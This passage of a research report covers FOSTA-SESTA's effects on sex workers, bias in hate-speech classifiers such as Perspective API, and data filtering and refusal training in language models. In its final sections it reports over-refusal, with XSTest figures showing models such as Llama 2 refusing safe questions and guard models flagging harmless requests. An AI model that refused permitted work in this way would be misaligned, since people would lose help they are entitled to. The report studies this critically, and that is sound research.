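Economists have looked for effects in crime figures instead. Craigslist opened its "erotic services" section in different cities at different times between 2002 and 2010. Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2024), in *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?*, used this timing to compare changes in violence between cities with the section and cities that did not have it yet. They estimate that the section probably reduced killings of women by 12% to 18% and reported rapes by 7% to 9%. They suggest this was because sex workers moved indoors and could screen clients better.

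The estimates have varied between versions. A 2017 abstract, quoted in Econlib's *Craigslist Redux* (2018), gave a 17.4% fall in killings. The same researchers' slides from December 2017, *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women*, gave a range of 1% to 17% and called the estimates for rape imprecise. The final article includes tests for a bias that can arise when places adopt something at different times.

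Outside researchers have also scrutinized the method, including in a full article, Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat's *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?* (2019), which appeared before the final version. The size of the effect is the hardest part to accept. If five of every 100 women killed in a city were sex workers, a website that saved all five would reduce killings of women by only 5%. For a fall of 12% or more, sex workers must make up at least that share of the women killed, or the section must also have protected other women. Police may not know that some victims sold sex, but the gap between 5% and 12% in this example is a reason to trust the direction of the finding more than its size.

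*Negotiated Safety?* (Tjaden and Makin, 2024) found that, across 120 urban areas between 2004 and 2018, killings of women were lower where interest in Backpage was higher. This agrees with the Craigslist result, but interest in a website is not the same as use of it, and areas with more interest in Backpage may differ in other ways that affect violence.

Neither study isolates the effect of the 2018 closures. If opening a site saved lives, closing it may have led to some deaths. But many sex workers moved to other websites instead of the street, so the number of deaths could be much smaller than the number of lives originally saved.

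### The supporters' answer

Supporters can argue that a law that scares companies out of a criminal market has worked even if nobody is prosecuted. GAO's account gives this some support, since some operators shut down and buyers on the remaining advertising sites encountered more spam and fraud. Traffickers may make less money if they have more trouble reaching buyers. But GAO did not count advertisements or victims, and buyers had other places to go.

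Supporters also wanted survivors to be able to sue. By March 2021 GAO had found only one person who had sought damages under the new offence, and a judge had dismissed the case. The Human Trafficking Institute, a legal research group, told GAO that survivors may not want to relive what happened to them, and that suing is easier after a conviction. In August 2021 the owner of cityxguide.com became the first person to plead guilty under the law.

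GAO's count omits suits under an older trafficking statute, some of which FOSTA-SESTA also exempted from section 230. These suits have proved difficult too. *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA's Constitutionality by Narrowing It* (2023), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, lists related cases, including an important win for Reddit in a federal appeals court and a decision that left the messaging company Snap immune. The right to sue is valuable to a survivor who can prove that a site knew what was happening to her, but few can.

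### Trafficked people and willing sex workers

The evidence suggests only that some trafficked people were probably worse off after the law. The FBI found them harder to locate, and victims who had used the closed safety forums lost the same warnings as everyone else. Nobody has shown that the harm outweighed the protection, which would require an estimate of how many people traffickers exploited before and after the law. Counts of criminal cases are a poor substitute. Federal trafficking cases had been falling since 2015, largely because prosecutors were bringing fewer of them.

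The case for net harm is stronger for adults who sold sex willingly. They gain little from a law against traffickers, so a serious loss of income is enough to leave them worse off. Sex workers who operated online were far more likely to report financial trouble than those on the street. It remains uncertain whether the law exposed sex workers to more violence.

Under the federal definition, these women do not belong to the group Congress set out to protect. Some supporters regard all prostitution as exploitation. On that view, the law was meant to help sex workers too, so their losses count directly against it. These supporters could reply that a woman who leaves prostitution because it no longer pays is better off. Some respondents to the *Erased* survey did leave, including one who returned to an office-hours job that did not accommodate her disabilities. Others, according to Blunt and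 Wolf, reluctantly went back to working under a pimp. Women who work under a pimp are at greater risk of trafficking, so harm to willing sex workers can become harm to the protected group.

### What the appeals court left standing

The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for sexual freedom, sued in June 2018 to have the law declared unconstitutional. Koszyk, Human Rights Watch, the Internet Archive and Alex Andrews, who co-founded a website for sex workers, joined the suit. On 7 July 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld the law but read it narrowly to avoid what it called "grave constitutional questions" (quoted in Woodhull Freedom Foundation, *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA*, 2023).

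According to EFF, which represented the plaintiffs, the court decided that promoting or facilitating prostitution means aiding and abetting it, for example by recruiting a sex worker or finding her a place of business. In trafficking cases, the law applies only to site operators who know they are assisting a trafficking venture. The law does not cover sex workers who advertise themselves, campaigns to legalise prostitution, or general advice on avoiding abuse.

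Most bad-date lists seem legally safe on this reading. But the court did not settle whether someone may give a list of safe clients to a particular sex worker, or provide web hosting to a business known to sell sex. Judges in other parts of the country do not have to follow the decision. EFF hoped the forums would reopen, but saw no sign that the major platforms would take the risk.

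## Automated detection of hate speech

Website operators concerned about what users will post can close a whole section, as Craigslist did in 2018, or use software to judge each post. Software that detects hateful posts is usually a classifier trained on comments that people have labelled. Researchers know most about Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017. It gives each comment that publishers submit a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026.

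### How a group's name becomes a sign of hate

Suppose people have labelled 100,000 comments and found 10,000 of them abusive. The name of a minority appears in 300 of the abusive comments (3%) and 450 of the harmless ones (0.5%). With no information about a new comment, a program should put the chance of abuse at 10%. If the only information is that the comment contains the name, it should put the chance at 40%, because 300 of the 750 labelled comments containing the name were abusive.

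The odds that a comment is abusive start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. The minority's name is six times as common in abusive comments as in harmless ones, so it raises the odds to 6 to 9, or 40%. If the comment also contains a second name with the same ratio, and the program counts it as separate evidence, the odds rise to 36 to 9, or 80%. The program can therefore rate a harmless sentence that mentions two minorities as more likely to be abusive than an insult that mentions none.

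The program's count is correct, since 40% of the comments containing the group's name were abusive. But it wrongly applies that average to a sentence such as "I am a gay man", even though any reader can tell from the other words that it isn't an attack. A program can learn to use those other words, but only if it has been trained on enough harmless sentences containing the name.

Jigsaw's own researchers found this fault in an early classifier, as *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes. They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the training comments were similar, more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic. "Homosexual"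 was four times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, while "heterosexual" was slightly rarer. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so a short, friendly sentence containing "gay" resembled them in both length and vocabulary.

The effect of a toxicity score depends on the threshold a website chooses, meaning the score above which it acts. Slides from a Jigsaw talk, published by Data Council, give the toxicity scores of some harmless sentences. An announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival was starting that day scored 0.82, a statement that being transgender is independent of sexual orientation scored 0.52, and a definition of a Muslim scored 0.46. A site that removed everything above 0.8 would have removed only the festival announcement, while one with a threshold of 0.4 would have removed all three sentences.

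The scores are also easy to misread. Hartmann and colleagues point out in their history of the service that Jigsaw scaled them as if half of all comments were toxic. Suppose that in such an even mixture a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity, or odds of 7 to 3. On a site where one comment in ten is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for the same comment fall to 7 to 27, or a chance of about 21%. A moderator there who assumed that comments scoring 0.7 were toxic would be wrong about four times in five.

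### Adding harmless examples

Dixon's team tried to repair the classifier by training it on more harmless sentences about the groups it misjudged. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, enough to restore the normal balance of toxic and harmless comments for each group's name at each comment length. To test the result, they filled the gaps in sentence patterns such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___" with the names of different groups. This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic.

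Repairing the classifier reduced the total gap between each name's false positive rate and the overall rate by 29%. Adding 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead did not reduce it at all, so the improvement came from the choice of examples, not the extra text. The repaired classifier ranked ordinary toxic comments above harmless ones almost exactly as well as the old one, and the differences between names in how much abuse it missed shrank slightly.

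On these tests, at least, this repair caused the classifier to miss almost no additional abuse. But it works only for words that engineers have thought to list, and Wikipedia articles contain few examples of friends teasing each other. It is least useful for reclaimed slurs, because the harmless examples a classifier would need are full of insults.

### African American English

A classifier can also learn to treat a dialect as a sign of hate speech. Many Black Americans use African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. According to a review in *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that features of this dialect were associated with hate-speech labels more often than features of white Americans' English were. In an experiment, Sap and colleagues also found that annotators who were told a tweet's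 probable dialect were less likely to call it offensive.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five published sets of labelled tweets. They then ran the classifiers on tweets from two groups of users. An earlier model had sorted the users by whether their vocabulary resembled that of mainly Black or mainly white neighbourhoods. The table gives results for one label from each classifier.

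| Who labelled the training tweets | Label | Tweets in Black-aligned language | Tweets in white-aligned language | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (about 25,000 tweets) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Crowdworkers (about 92,000 tweets) | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Researchers (about 17,000 tweets) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Researchers (about 20,000 tweets) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
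| Feminist and anti-racist activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |

These figures are the shares of all tweets that were flagged, not false positive rates, because nobody had checked which tweets were abusive. Some of the gap could reflect real differences in what people wrote. Davidson and his co-authors thought this unlikely for racism and hate speech, since Black Americans are more often the targets of both than the source. They also compared only tweets that contained the same word. One variant of the n-word, which Black speakers often use among themselves, was 15 times as common in the Black-aligned tweets. Among tweets containing it, the classifier trained on the smaller crowdworker set called 58% of the Black-aligned ones hate speech and 65% of the white-aligned ones, so the gap reversed. Among tweets containing a sexist insult, the classifier trained on the larger set still flagged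 Black-aligned ones 2.7 times as often.

Much, but not all, of the burden therefore comes from which words people use, as in the invented filter at the start of this report. Some comes from how researchers gathered the tweets. They searched for words on lists of hateful terms. Because some of those terms are everyday words in African American English, the collections contained too many harmless tweets by its speakers, and annotators often labelled those tweets offensive.

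Telling annotators about dialect is easy, but an annotator who makes allowances for it may excuse real abuse. For example, the annotator may let off a man who abuses a woman in African American English, and she may well be Black herself. Using expert annotators does not necessarily prevent bias either. The activists who labelled the tweets in the last row of the table presumably wanted to protect minorities, yet the classifier trained on their labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as other tweets.

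### Rudeness and hatred

In 2021 Dias Oliva and colleagues compared the scores that Perspective gave to tweets by drag queens and by white nationalists. Many of the drag queens received higher toxicity scores than the white nationalists. Drag performers often greet one another with mock insults, while a white nationalist can argue politely that other races should leave the country.

Perspective scores comments for toxicity, and Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw never claimed that the score measured hatred, but researchers and websites used it to look for hate speech. Rudeness is a poor proxy for hostility in communities where people use rude language to show affection.

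The same year, Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a set of short sentences that each test one ability, such as telling a threat from its denial. Perspective made fewer kinds of mistake than the research models they tested, but it had serious trouble with reclaimed slurs, negation, and counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate, often by quoting it. The researchers found no systematic bias against any particular group, though the tests did not cover dialect or hatred expressed without hostile words. Together with Dixon's results, this suggests that Jigsaw had made progress on group names but still had problems with harder uses of hostile words.

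### Posts that describe racism

Posts that report racism often name a race or repeat an insult, and a classifier may have learned to associate both with abuse. Researchers examined posts on a neighbourhood-based social network in which users described being targets of racism. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent large language models, disproportionately flagged these posts as toxic.

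Human users also disproportionately flagged them for removal. Sending doubtful posts to human reviewers is the usual remedy for software's mistakes, but it may not help much if the reviewers share the software's tendency. That shared tendency also makes the fault harder to correct at its source, since classifiers learn from human judgments.

In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who merely saw such a post being suppressed thought worse of the community and of their own place in it. The inequality in the opening section includes only the harm to the author of each removed post. But one removal can also harm others in the group who notice it, so a platform may do far more damage than the number of wrongful removals suggests.

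The researchers then reworded the platform's guidelines, and users across the political spectrum became less likely to silence such posts. This fix is attractive because it needs no new software and nobody has to guess a user's race. But it only influences people who read the guidelines and decide whether to report a post. A classifier trained on old reports would not change until someone retrained it.

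### Five services and five million queries

Most websites buy or borrow their moderation software. Hartmann, Oueslati and their co-authors tested five moderation services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They used four existing collections of sentences that people had marked as hateful or harmless. The table compares results on a collection of short posts with openly hateful language and on one that focuses on stereotypes and implied insults.

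| Service | Open hatred: harmless posts flagged | Open hatred: hateful posts missed | Implied hatred: harmless posts flagged | Implied hatred: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Every service flagged more harmless posts where hostile words were common and missed more hateful posts where those words were rare. Google's service caught 96% of the openly hateful posts but also flagged about three-quarters of the harmless ones. Its documentation warns customers, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy".

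Researchers often collect harmless posts for such collections because they look hateful, so the error rates on ordinary comments should be lower. Perspective did much better on long comments of a type that Jigsaw had published, flagging 3.3% of the harmless ones and missing 20.9% of the toxic ones. Even at these rates, most flagged comments would be harmless where abuse is rare. If 100 of 10,000 comments were abusive, Perspective would catch 79 of them and also flag 327 harmless ones, about four for each abusive comment caught.

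Errors were more common for some groups than for others. In one collection of largely machine-written sentences, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people toxic, though only 200 were. To measure the effect of a group's name alone, the researchers replaced words for a majority group with words for a minority and compared the scores. Words for gay, lesbian and transgender people raised hate scores the most, and did so in every service. The word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24, which is enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold. Words for Latino people often lowered the score slightly.

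A lower score makes an attack on Latino people easier to miss. The researchers suspect that the services were trained on too few examples of such attacks. The services made both errors with gay and transgender people, flagging harmless sentences that named them and missing coded attacks that did not.

Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of the mistakes their audit found. Among harmless sentences that Perspective had wrongly flagged, only 6% were neutral statements that merely named a group. The share was between 15% and 27% for the other four services. Jigsaw had published Perspective's early failure, run a public competition on it and tried to correct it, and the lower share is some evidence that the effort worked. Slurs were the largest cause of Perspective's remaining mistakes.

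The audit is most useful for showing that the same service can be both too strict and too lenient, depending on the posts. OpenAI's service was among the more accurate, but it flagged 41% of the harmless posts in one collection and missed 53% of the hateful ones in another. Companies change these services without notice, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

### Slurs that members use among themselves

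An obvious way to improve the handling of reclaimed slurs is to ask the people they target. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 people through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Each judged 100 posts containing a slur for a community they belonged to: the n-word, an anti-gay slur or a sexist insult. They said whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, and whether they would want software to report the post if its author belonged to the group and if the author did not.

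The annotators seldom agreed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the highest score for any question was 0.33, and scores on whether a slur was reclaimed ranged from 0.05 to 0.18. Missing context caused some of the disagreement. One annotator thought a post referred to a Beyoncé album, while another could make no sense of it. Interviews suggested that people's own histories with the words also mattered. A platform that takes a majority vote among community members will therefore still overrule many of them.

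Perspective's scores were closer to what annotators wanted when the annotators imagined that an outsider had written the post. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 when they imagined an outsider and 0.42 when they imagined a member of the group. Every post containing the word scored at least 0.40. Perspective also gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the author used the British slang term for them.

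In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) examined whether newer systems do better on the same 300 posts. They tested four general-purpose language models (including OpenAI's GPT-4o), four systems built for moderation, and Perspective. Agreement with the annotators' majority view ranged from slightly worse than chance to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was worst for the n-word. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems beat that, and only with extra help from the researchers.

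The instructions defined reclaimed and derogatory use. The systems immediately began using the vocabulary of these definitions, but they used it to justify both answers. "Reclamatory", which came from the instructions, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a post containing the n-word was *derogatory*. Decisions improved for four systems and got worse for two, while two others could not take instructions. Google's moderation system ShieldGemma improved from 0.45 to 0.64 on a combined measure of accuracy at recognising reclaimed use. But it did so by lowering its scores for nearly everything, including derogatory posts, so it would also miss more abuse.

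The study is weaker evidence of the systems' incompetence than its figures suggest. A system can't agree closely with a majority of annotators who hardly agree with one another. The scoring also assumed that a member of the group had written each post, but the systems were given this assumption only with the definitions, which may explain some of their improvement. Posts that annotators had marked as neither form of reclamation counted as derogatory, so that category could include slang for cigarettes. WildGuard, which flagged every reclaimed post, was built to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

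GPT-4o and the other systems date from around 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable. The newer models might well recognise song lyrics or British slang that older systems missed. But they still cannot identify who wrote an anonymous post, and the annotators' answers depended on who the author was.

### What it costs to spare harmless posts

A website can immediately reduce wrongful removals by raising its threshold for removing comments, and it can limit the change to comments that contain a particular word. In an invented example, 750 comments contain a minority's name. Of these, 300 are attacks and 450 are harmless comments written by members of the minority. At a low threshold the site removes 240 attacks and 180 harmless comments, and at a higher one it removes 150 attacks and 45 harmless comments.

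| Threshold | Attacks removed | Attacks left up | Harmless comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 240 | 60 | 180 |
| High | 150 | 150 | 45 |

The higher threshold leaves up 135 more harmless comments but also 90 more attacks. Members of the group gain only if an attack does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrongful removal (135 ÷ 90 = 1.5). Raising the threshold only for comments that name the group gives the weakest protection to the people who complained. Balanced training data avoids this dilemma because it improves how the model ranks comments, whereas raising the threshold only changes the cutoff.

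Lowering the threshold can also be right. On the collection of largely machine-written insults, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless sentences but missed 75% of hateful ones. It usually gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. Jigsaw advised against leaving decisions wholly to software and published some guidance on thresholds, while most of its competitors left customers to guess which threshold to use.

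Context would help more than any threshold. Hartmann and colleagues propose that a successor to Perspective take into account who is speaking, to whom, and what came before. That could separate a reclaimed slur from an attack and a quotation from a threat. But to identify a post as written by a gay man, the system would need a record of who is gay, which could do great harm if it leaked or if a hostile government demanded it. An attacker could also falsely claim to belong to the group. A system that used only the conversation, such as whether the other person replied with a joke, would need less personal information, but it would still fail on a post that nobody had answered.

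Human reviewers can consider context without storing it, and Chance and Chang recommend sending them the posts whose meaning depends on the speaker. This takes time and money, and the research on posts about racism is a reason to train the reviewers and check their decisions too.

### The end of Perspective

In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool has fallen. It is offering no direct help with moving to another service. Researchers could query the tool for free, which made it a convenient place to look for errors, and 241 papers had used or studied it.

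Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A website that kept the same threshold would have started leaving up many comments it used to remove, without anyone there deciding to. If someone measured the false positive rate for Black or gay users one year, that figure may have been wrong by the next.

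Performance also varied by language. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so people who faced abuse in Hindi got much less protection. German text scored as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. AI developers used the same scores to filter their training data, which spread the errors beyond moderation.

Hartmann, Tonneau and their co-authors have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still study the old mistakes. They found no existing replacement that meets the standards they propose. Detoxify, a popular free alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its makers warn that it treats swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone. OpenAI's free moderation service can change without a change of name, as Perspective did. ShieldGemma applies rules given in written instructions, which a site can correct,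 but whoever writes the instructions decides what counts as hate.

The researchers caution that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published training data, descriptions of its models and its own tests for bias. Closed competitors may be better or worse, but outsiders have much less evidence to judge them by. A small publisher that relied on the free service must now choose one of those competitors, hire moderators, or leave comments unfiltered, which would end both the wrongful removals and the protection.

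## Filters and refusals in language models

AI developers have used Perspective's scores to choose what their language models learn from. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from a large collection of writing, most of it copied from the web. To keep a model from producing hatred or dangerous advice, developers can delete some of that writing before training and later train the model to decline certain requests. Both measures, which are partly meant to protect minorities, rely on proxies.

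### A list of banned words

Google researchers assembled C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a collection of web pages, to train a language model. They cleaned it by deleting every page containing any word on a list that included "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. The list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions, where a match removes one suggestion rather than a whole page.

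In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) grouped 100,000 of the pages the list had removed by vocabulary and found that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identity words they checked, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to get a page deleted. In a small sample that they read, they judged 22% of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless.

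The gap between dialects was much wider. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. A program inferred each page's dialect from its vocabulary, as in Davidson's study of tweets. It probably mislabelled some pages, though it would have to be very wrong to produce a sevenfold difference by accident. Pages in African American English made up 0.07% of C4 after the cleaning, and the removal rates imply that they were already rare before it, at about 0.11%.

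When a filter removes a page from C4, the page stays online and its author loses nothing, unlike the author of a deleted social media post. Any harm falls on people who later use a model trained on too little writing like theirs. Researchers have to test models to find that harm.

### Less toxic models and minority dialects

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues tried four methods of reducing toxicity in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One trained the model further on harmless comments, two used another program to steer its choice of words, and one generated ten continuations of a text and kept the least toxic.

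The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely ones. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities such as gay people or Muslims.

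The other steering method had an adjustable strength. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and at high strength the ratio reached almost 400. A ratio that extreme mostly reflects the measure breaking down once a model assigns ordinary words almost no probability, so human judgments are more informative. Crowdworkers compared continuations of 100 unfinished tweets, half in each dialect. The altered models wrote less toxic text, but when the tweet was in African American English, the quality of their text fell further and all of them were more likely to change the subject.

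All four methods relied on comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless, so they inherited the labellers' tendency to mistake dialect and group names for abuse.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) found a similar pattern in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They removed C4 pages that Perspective scored above a chosen threshold for toxicity and trained a new model on the rest. Their strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the pages. Only 0.6% of C4 pages scored 0.5 or more, so Perspective had rated nearly everything this filter discarded as probably harmless. The resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened most for African American English and for sentences about women and ethnic minorities. The unfiltered model had predicted sentences about actresses and actors equally well.

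The filter also partly worked as intended. Human raters scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.11 to 0.02 when the opening text was in African American English, and from 0.10 to 0.04 when it was in white-aligned English. These averages are imprecise because each group had 100 continuations, but speakers of the minority dialect seem to have received at least as much of the protection, though they also received more of the damage.

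Further filtering would probably have protected them less. After the researchers applied their strongest measures, raters judged most of the text that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. About 30% of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Further attempts to lower the score would increasingly have suppressed harmless text.

Welbl and colleagues also showed that prediction tests can miss a severe bias. A model's loss on a text is −ln(*p*) ÷ *n*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the text and *n* is the text's length in words or parts of words. Suppose a filter on the model's output lets any given text through with a probability of at least *ε*. Filtering then leaves *p* at no less than *ε* times its old value, so the loss rises by at most −ln(*ε*) ÷ *n*. If a filter blocked 99 of every 100 texts about actresses, and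 each was 100 words long, the loss on those texts would rise by at most 0.046. The unfiltered model's loss on sentences about actresses was 3.41, so the change would be hard to notice.

In response to complaints about reclaimed slurs, the DeepMind researchers said they did not think it safe for a language model to use such words, even though people can, because a model belongs to no group. This is reasonable for what a model writes, but a model also has to understand what people write to it. Xu and colleagues warned that speakers of African American English might have to switch to white-aligned English to get good results.

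### What developers say about their data now

Outsiders can seldom check recent models this way. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models for *What Are They Filtering Out?* and found that developers were disclosing less than before. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention a filter for harmful content. In its report on the Gemma models, Google said only that it used rules of thumb and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text.

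The two researchers also ran seven filters on pages from a 2024 web crawl and counted how many mentions of well-known people each filter would delete. Four of the seven appear below. "Post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
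| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list affected women most, as Stranisci and Hardmeier concluded of filters in general, but the quality filters, which select text by its similarity to trusted writing, deleted far more and affected men more. By these figures, the word list would have lowered women's share of the people mentioned from 21.5% to 21.2%, while the Reddit comparison would have raised it to 24.7%.

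Quality filters may now matter more than toxicity filters because they discard so much. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web pages in the training data of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, were the 10% that a classifier rated highest for quality. Such a filter can exclude a minority's writing without targeting the minority, simply because the writing does not resemble an encyclopedia. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, ran the filters from an earlier OLMo dataset on sentences containing the slang. The results suggested that quality filters, not toxicity filters, might explain why the slang was scarce.

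Some developers still remove a fixed share of text as toxic. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open multilingual models whose training data excludes the 5% of documents in each language that classifiers score as most toxic. If only 1% of the documents in some language were toxic, at least four in five of those dropped would be harmless. Applying the same share to every language therefore removes more harmless writing from languages with less abuse.

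Classifiers for dangerous content make many mistakes too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) checked 975 documents that a safety classifier had placed in its most severe category. It confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% harmless, including source code and chemical safety data sheets. Documents rated harmful stayed in the training data, paired with generated reflections, so the model still trained on those that had been misclassified.

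A further check can also keep harmless documents in the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether filtering out dangerous knowledge makes a model safer. For the last stage of training, a word list alone removed 9.36% of the documents. Having a classifier review the documents the list had caught reduced that share to 4.96%. The first and much larger stage had no such review, and the list removed 8.42% of its documents.

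### How a model learns to refuse

A model trained only to predict text will continue a request for a bomb recipe as readily as one for a cake recipe. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations that answer dangerous requests with polite refusals. Often, people then compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which they prefer, and the developers adjust the model until its answers score well with that program. OpenAI found that an early version of GPT-4 answered unsafe requests, and trained later versions to refuse them.

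A language model can learn the same kind of shortcut as a hate-speech classifier. If nearly every training example containing "kill" is a request for help with violence, the model may refuse even someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call this lexical overfitting. They inferred this from how models behaved, because the developers had not published their training data.

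The XSTest benchmark contains 250 safe questions that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. The safe questions come in ten types, including figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions and historical events. Most unsafe questions differ from a safe one by only a few words, so a model that relies on vocabulary will get one of the pair wrong. The researchers read every model's answers themselves. Some models in the table ran with a system prompt, which is instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

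| Model (2023) | Safe questions refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions refused | Unsafe questions partly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
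| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 declined to explain how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty* and refused about a third of the questions on historical events. Meta dropped the prompt after the researchers and others criticised it. Llama 2 was ten times the size of the Mistral model and generally more capable, so it probably refused more often than the Mistral model because of its safety training.

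Röttger and colleagues considered refusing a safe question less serious than answering an unsafe one, because a refusal makes a model less helpful but "does not obviously cause harm itself". That is fair when the question is about a video game, but less so when a suicidal person or a security worker needs the answer. They also warned that some of their test questions are contrived, and that a good score does not prove a model will behave well elsewhere.

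### Guard models

Many services now use a separate guard model to decide whether each request is safe before it reaches the main model. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guard model to weigh the strongest innocent reading of a request against the strongest harmful one. On XSTest, it wrongly flagged 4.0% of the safe questions, compared with 4.8% for the slower model it learned from, and missed 4.5% of the unsafe ones.

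The same guard wrongly flagged 40% of the safe requests in AEGIS2.0, another collection. Labelers draw the line between safe and unsafe differently across such collections, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a low false positive rate on XSTest does not guarantee a low rate on other collections.

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, attribute many wrongful refusals to guards that judge only the request. Such a guard may block a worrying question that the main model would have answered with a warning or sound advice. Their alternative uses the main model's internal activity to predict whether its answer will be harmful, and intervenes only if it predicts harm. They report far fewer needless refusals at about the same level of safety. This approach targets harmful answers more directly, but it relies more on the main model's training to produce safe answers to dangerous requests.

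### Hostile requests and the groups they target

When a model refuses to write abuse about a minority, it protects that minority. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested whether models protect every group equally. They inserted the name of each of 41 groups into 800 hostile requests, such as one for an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs in technology firms, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1.

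The models generally protected marginalised groups more. They refused most often when the target was transgender, Mexican, Jewish or Muslim, and least often when it was American, Canadian, French or Taoist. Although women are a frequent target of abuse, the models refused requests about women less often than requests about transgender people, and about as rarely as requests about men. For GPT-4o, the differences between genders were not statistically significant.

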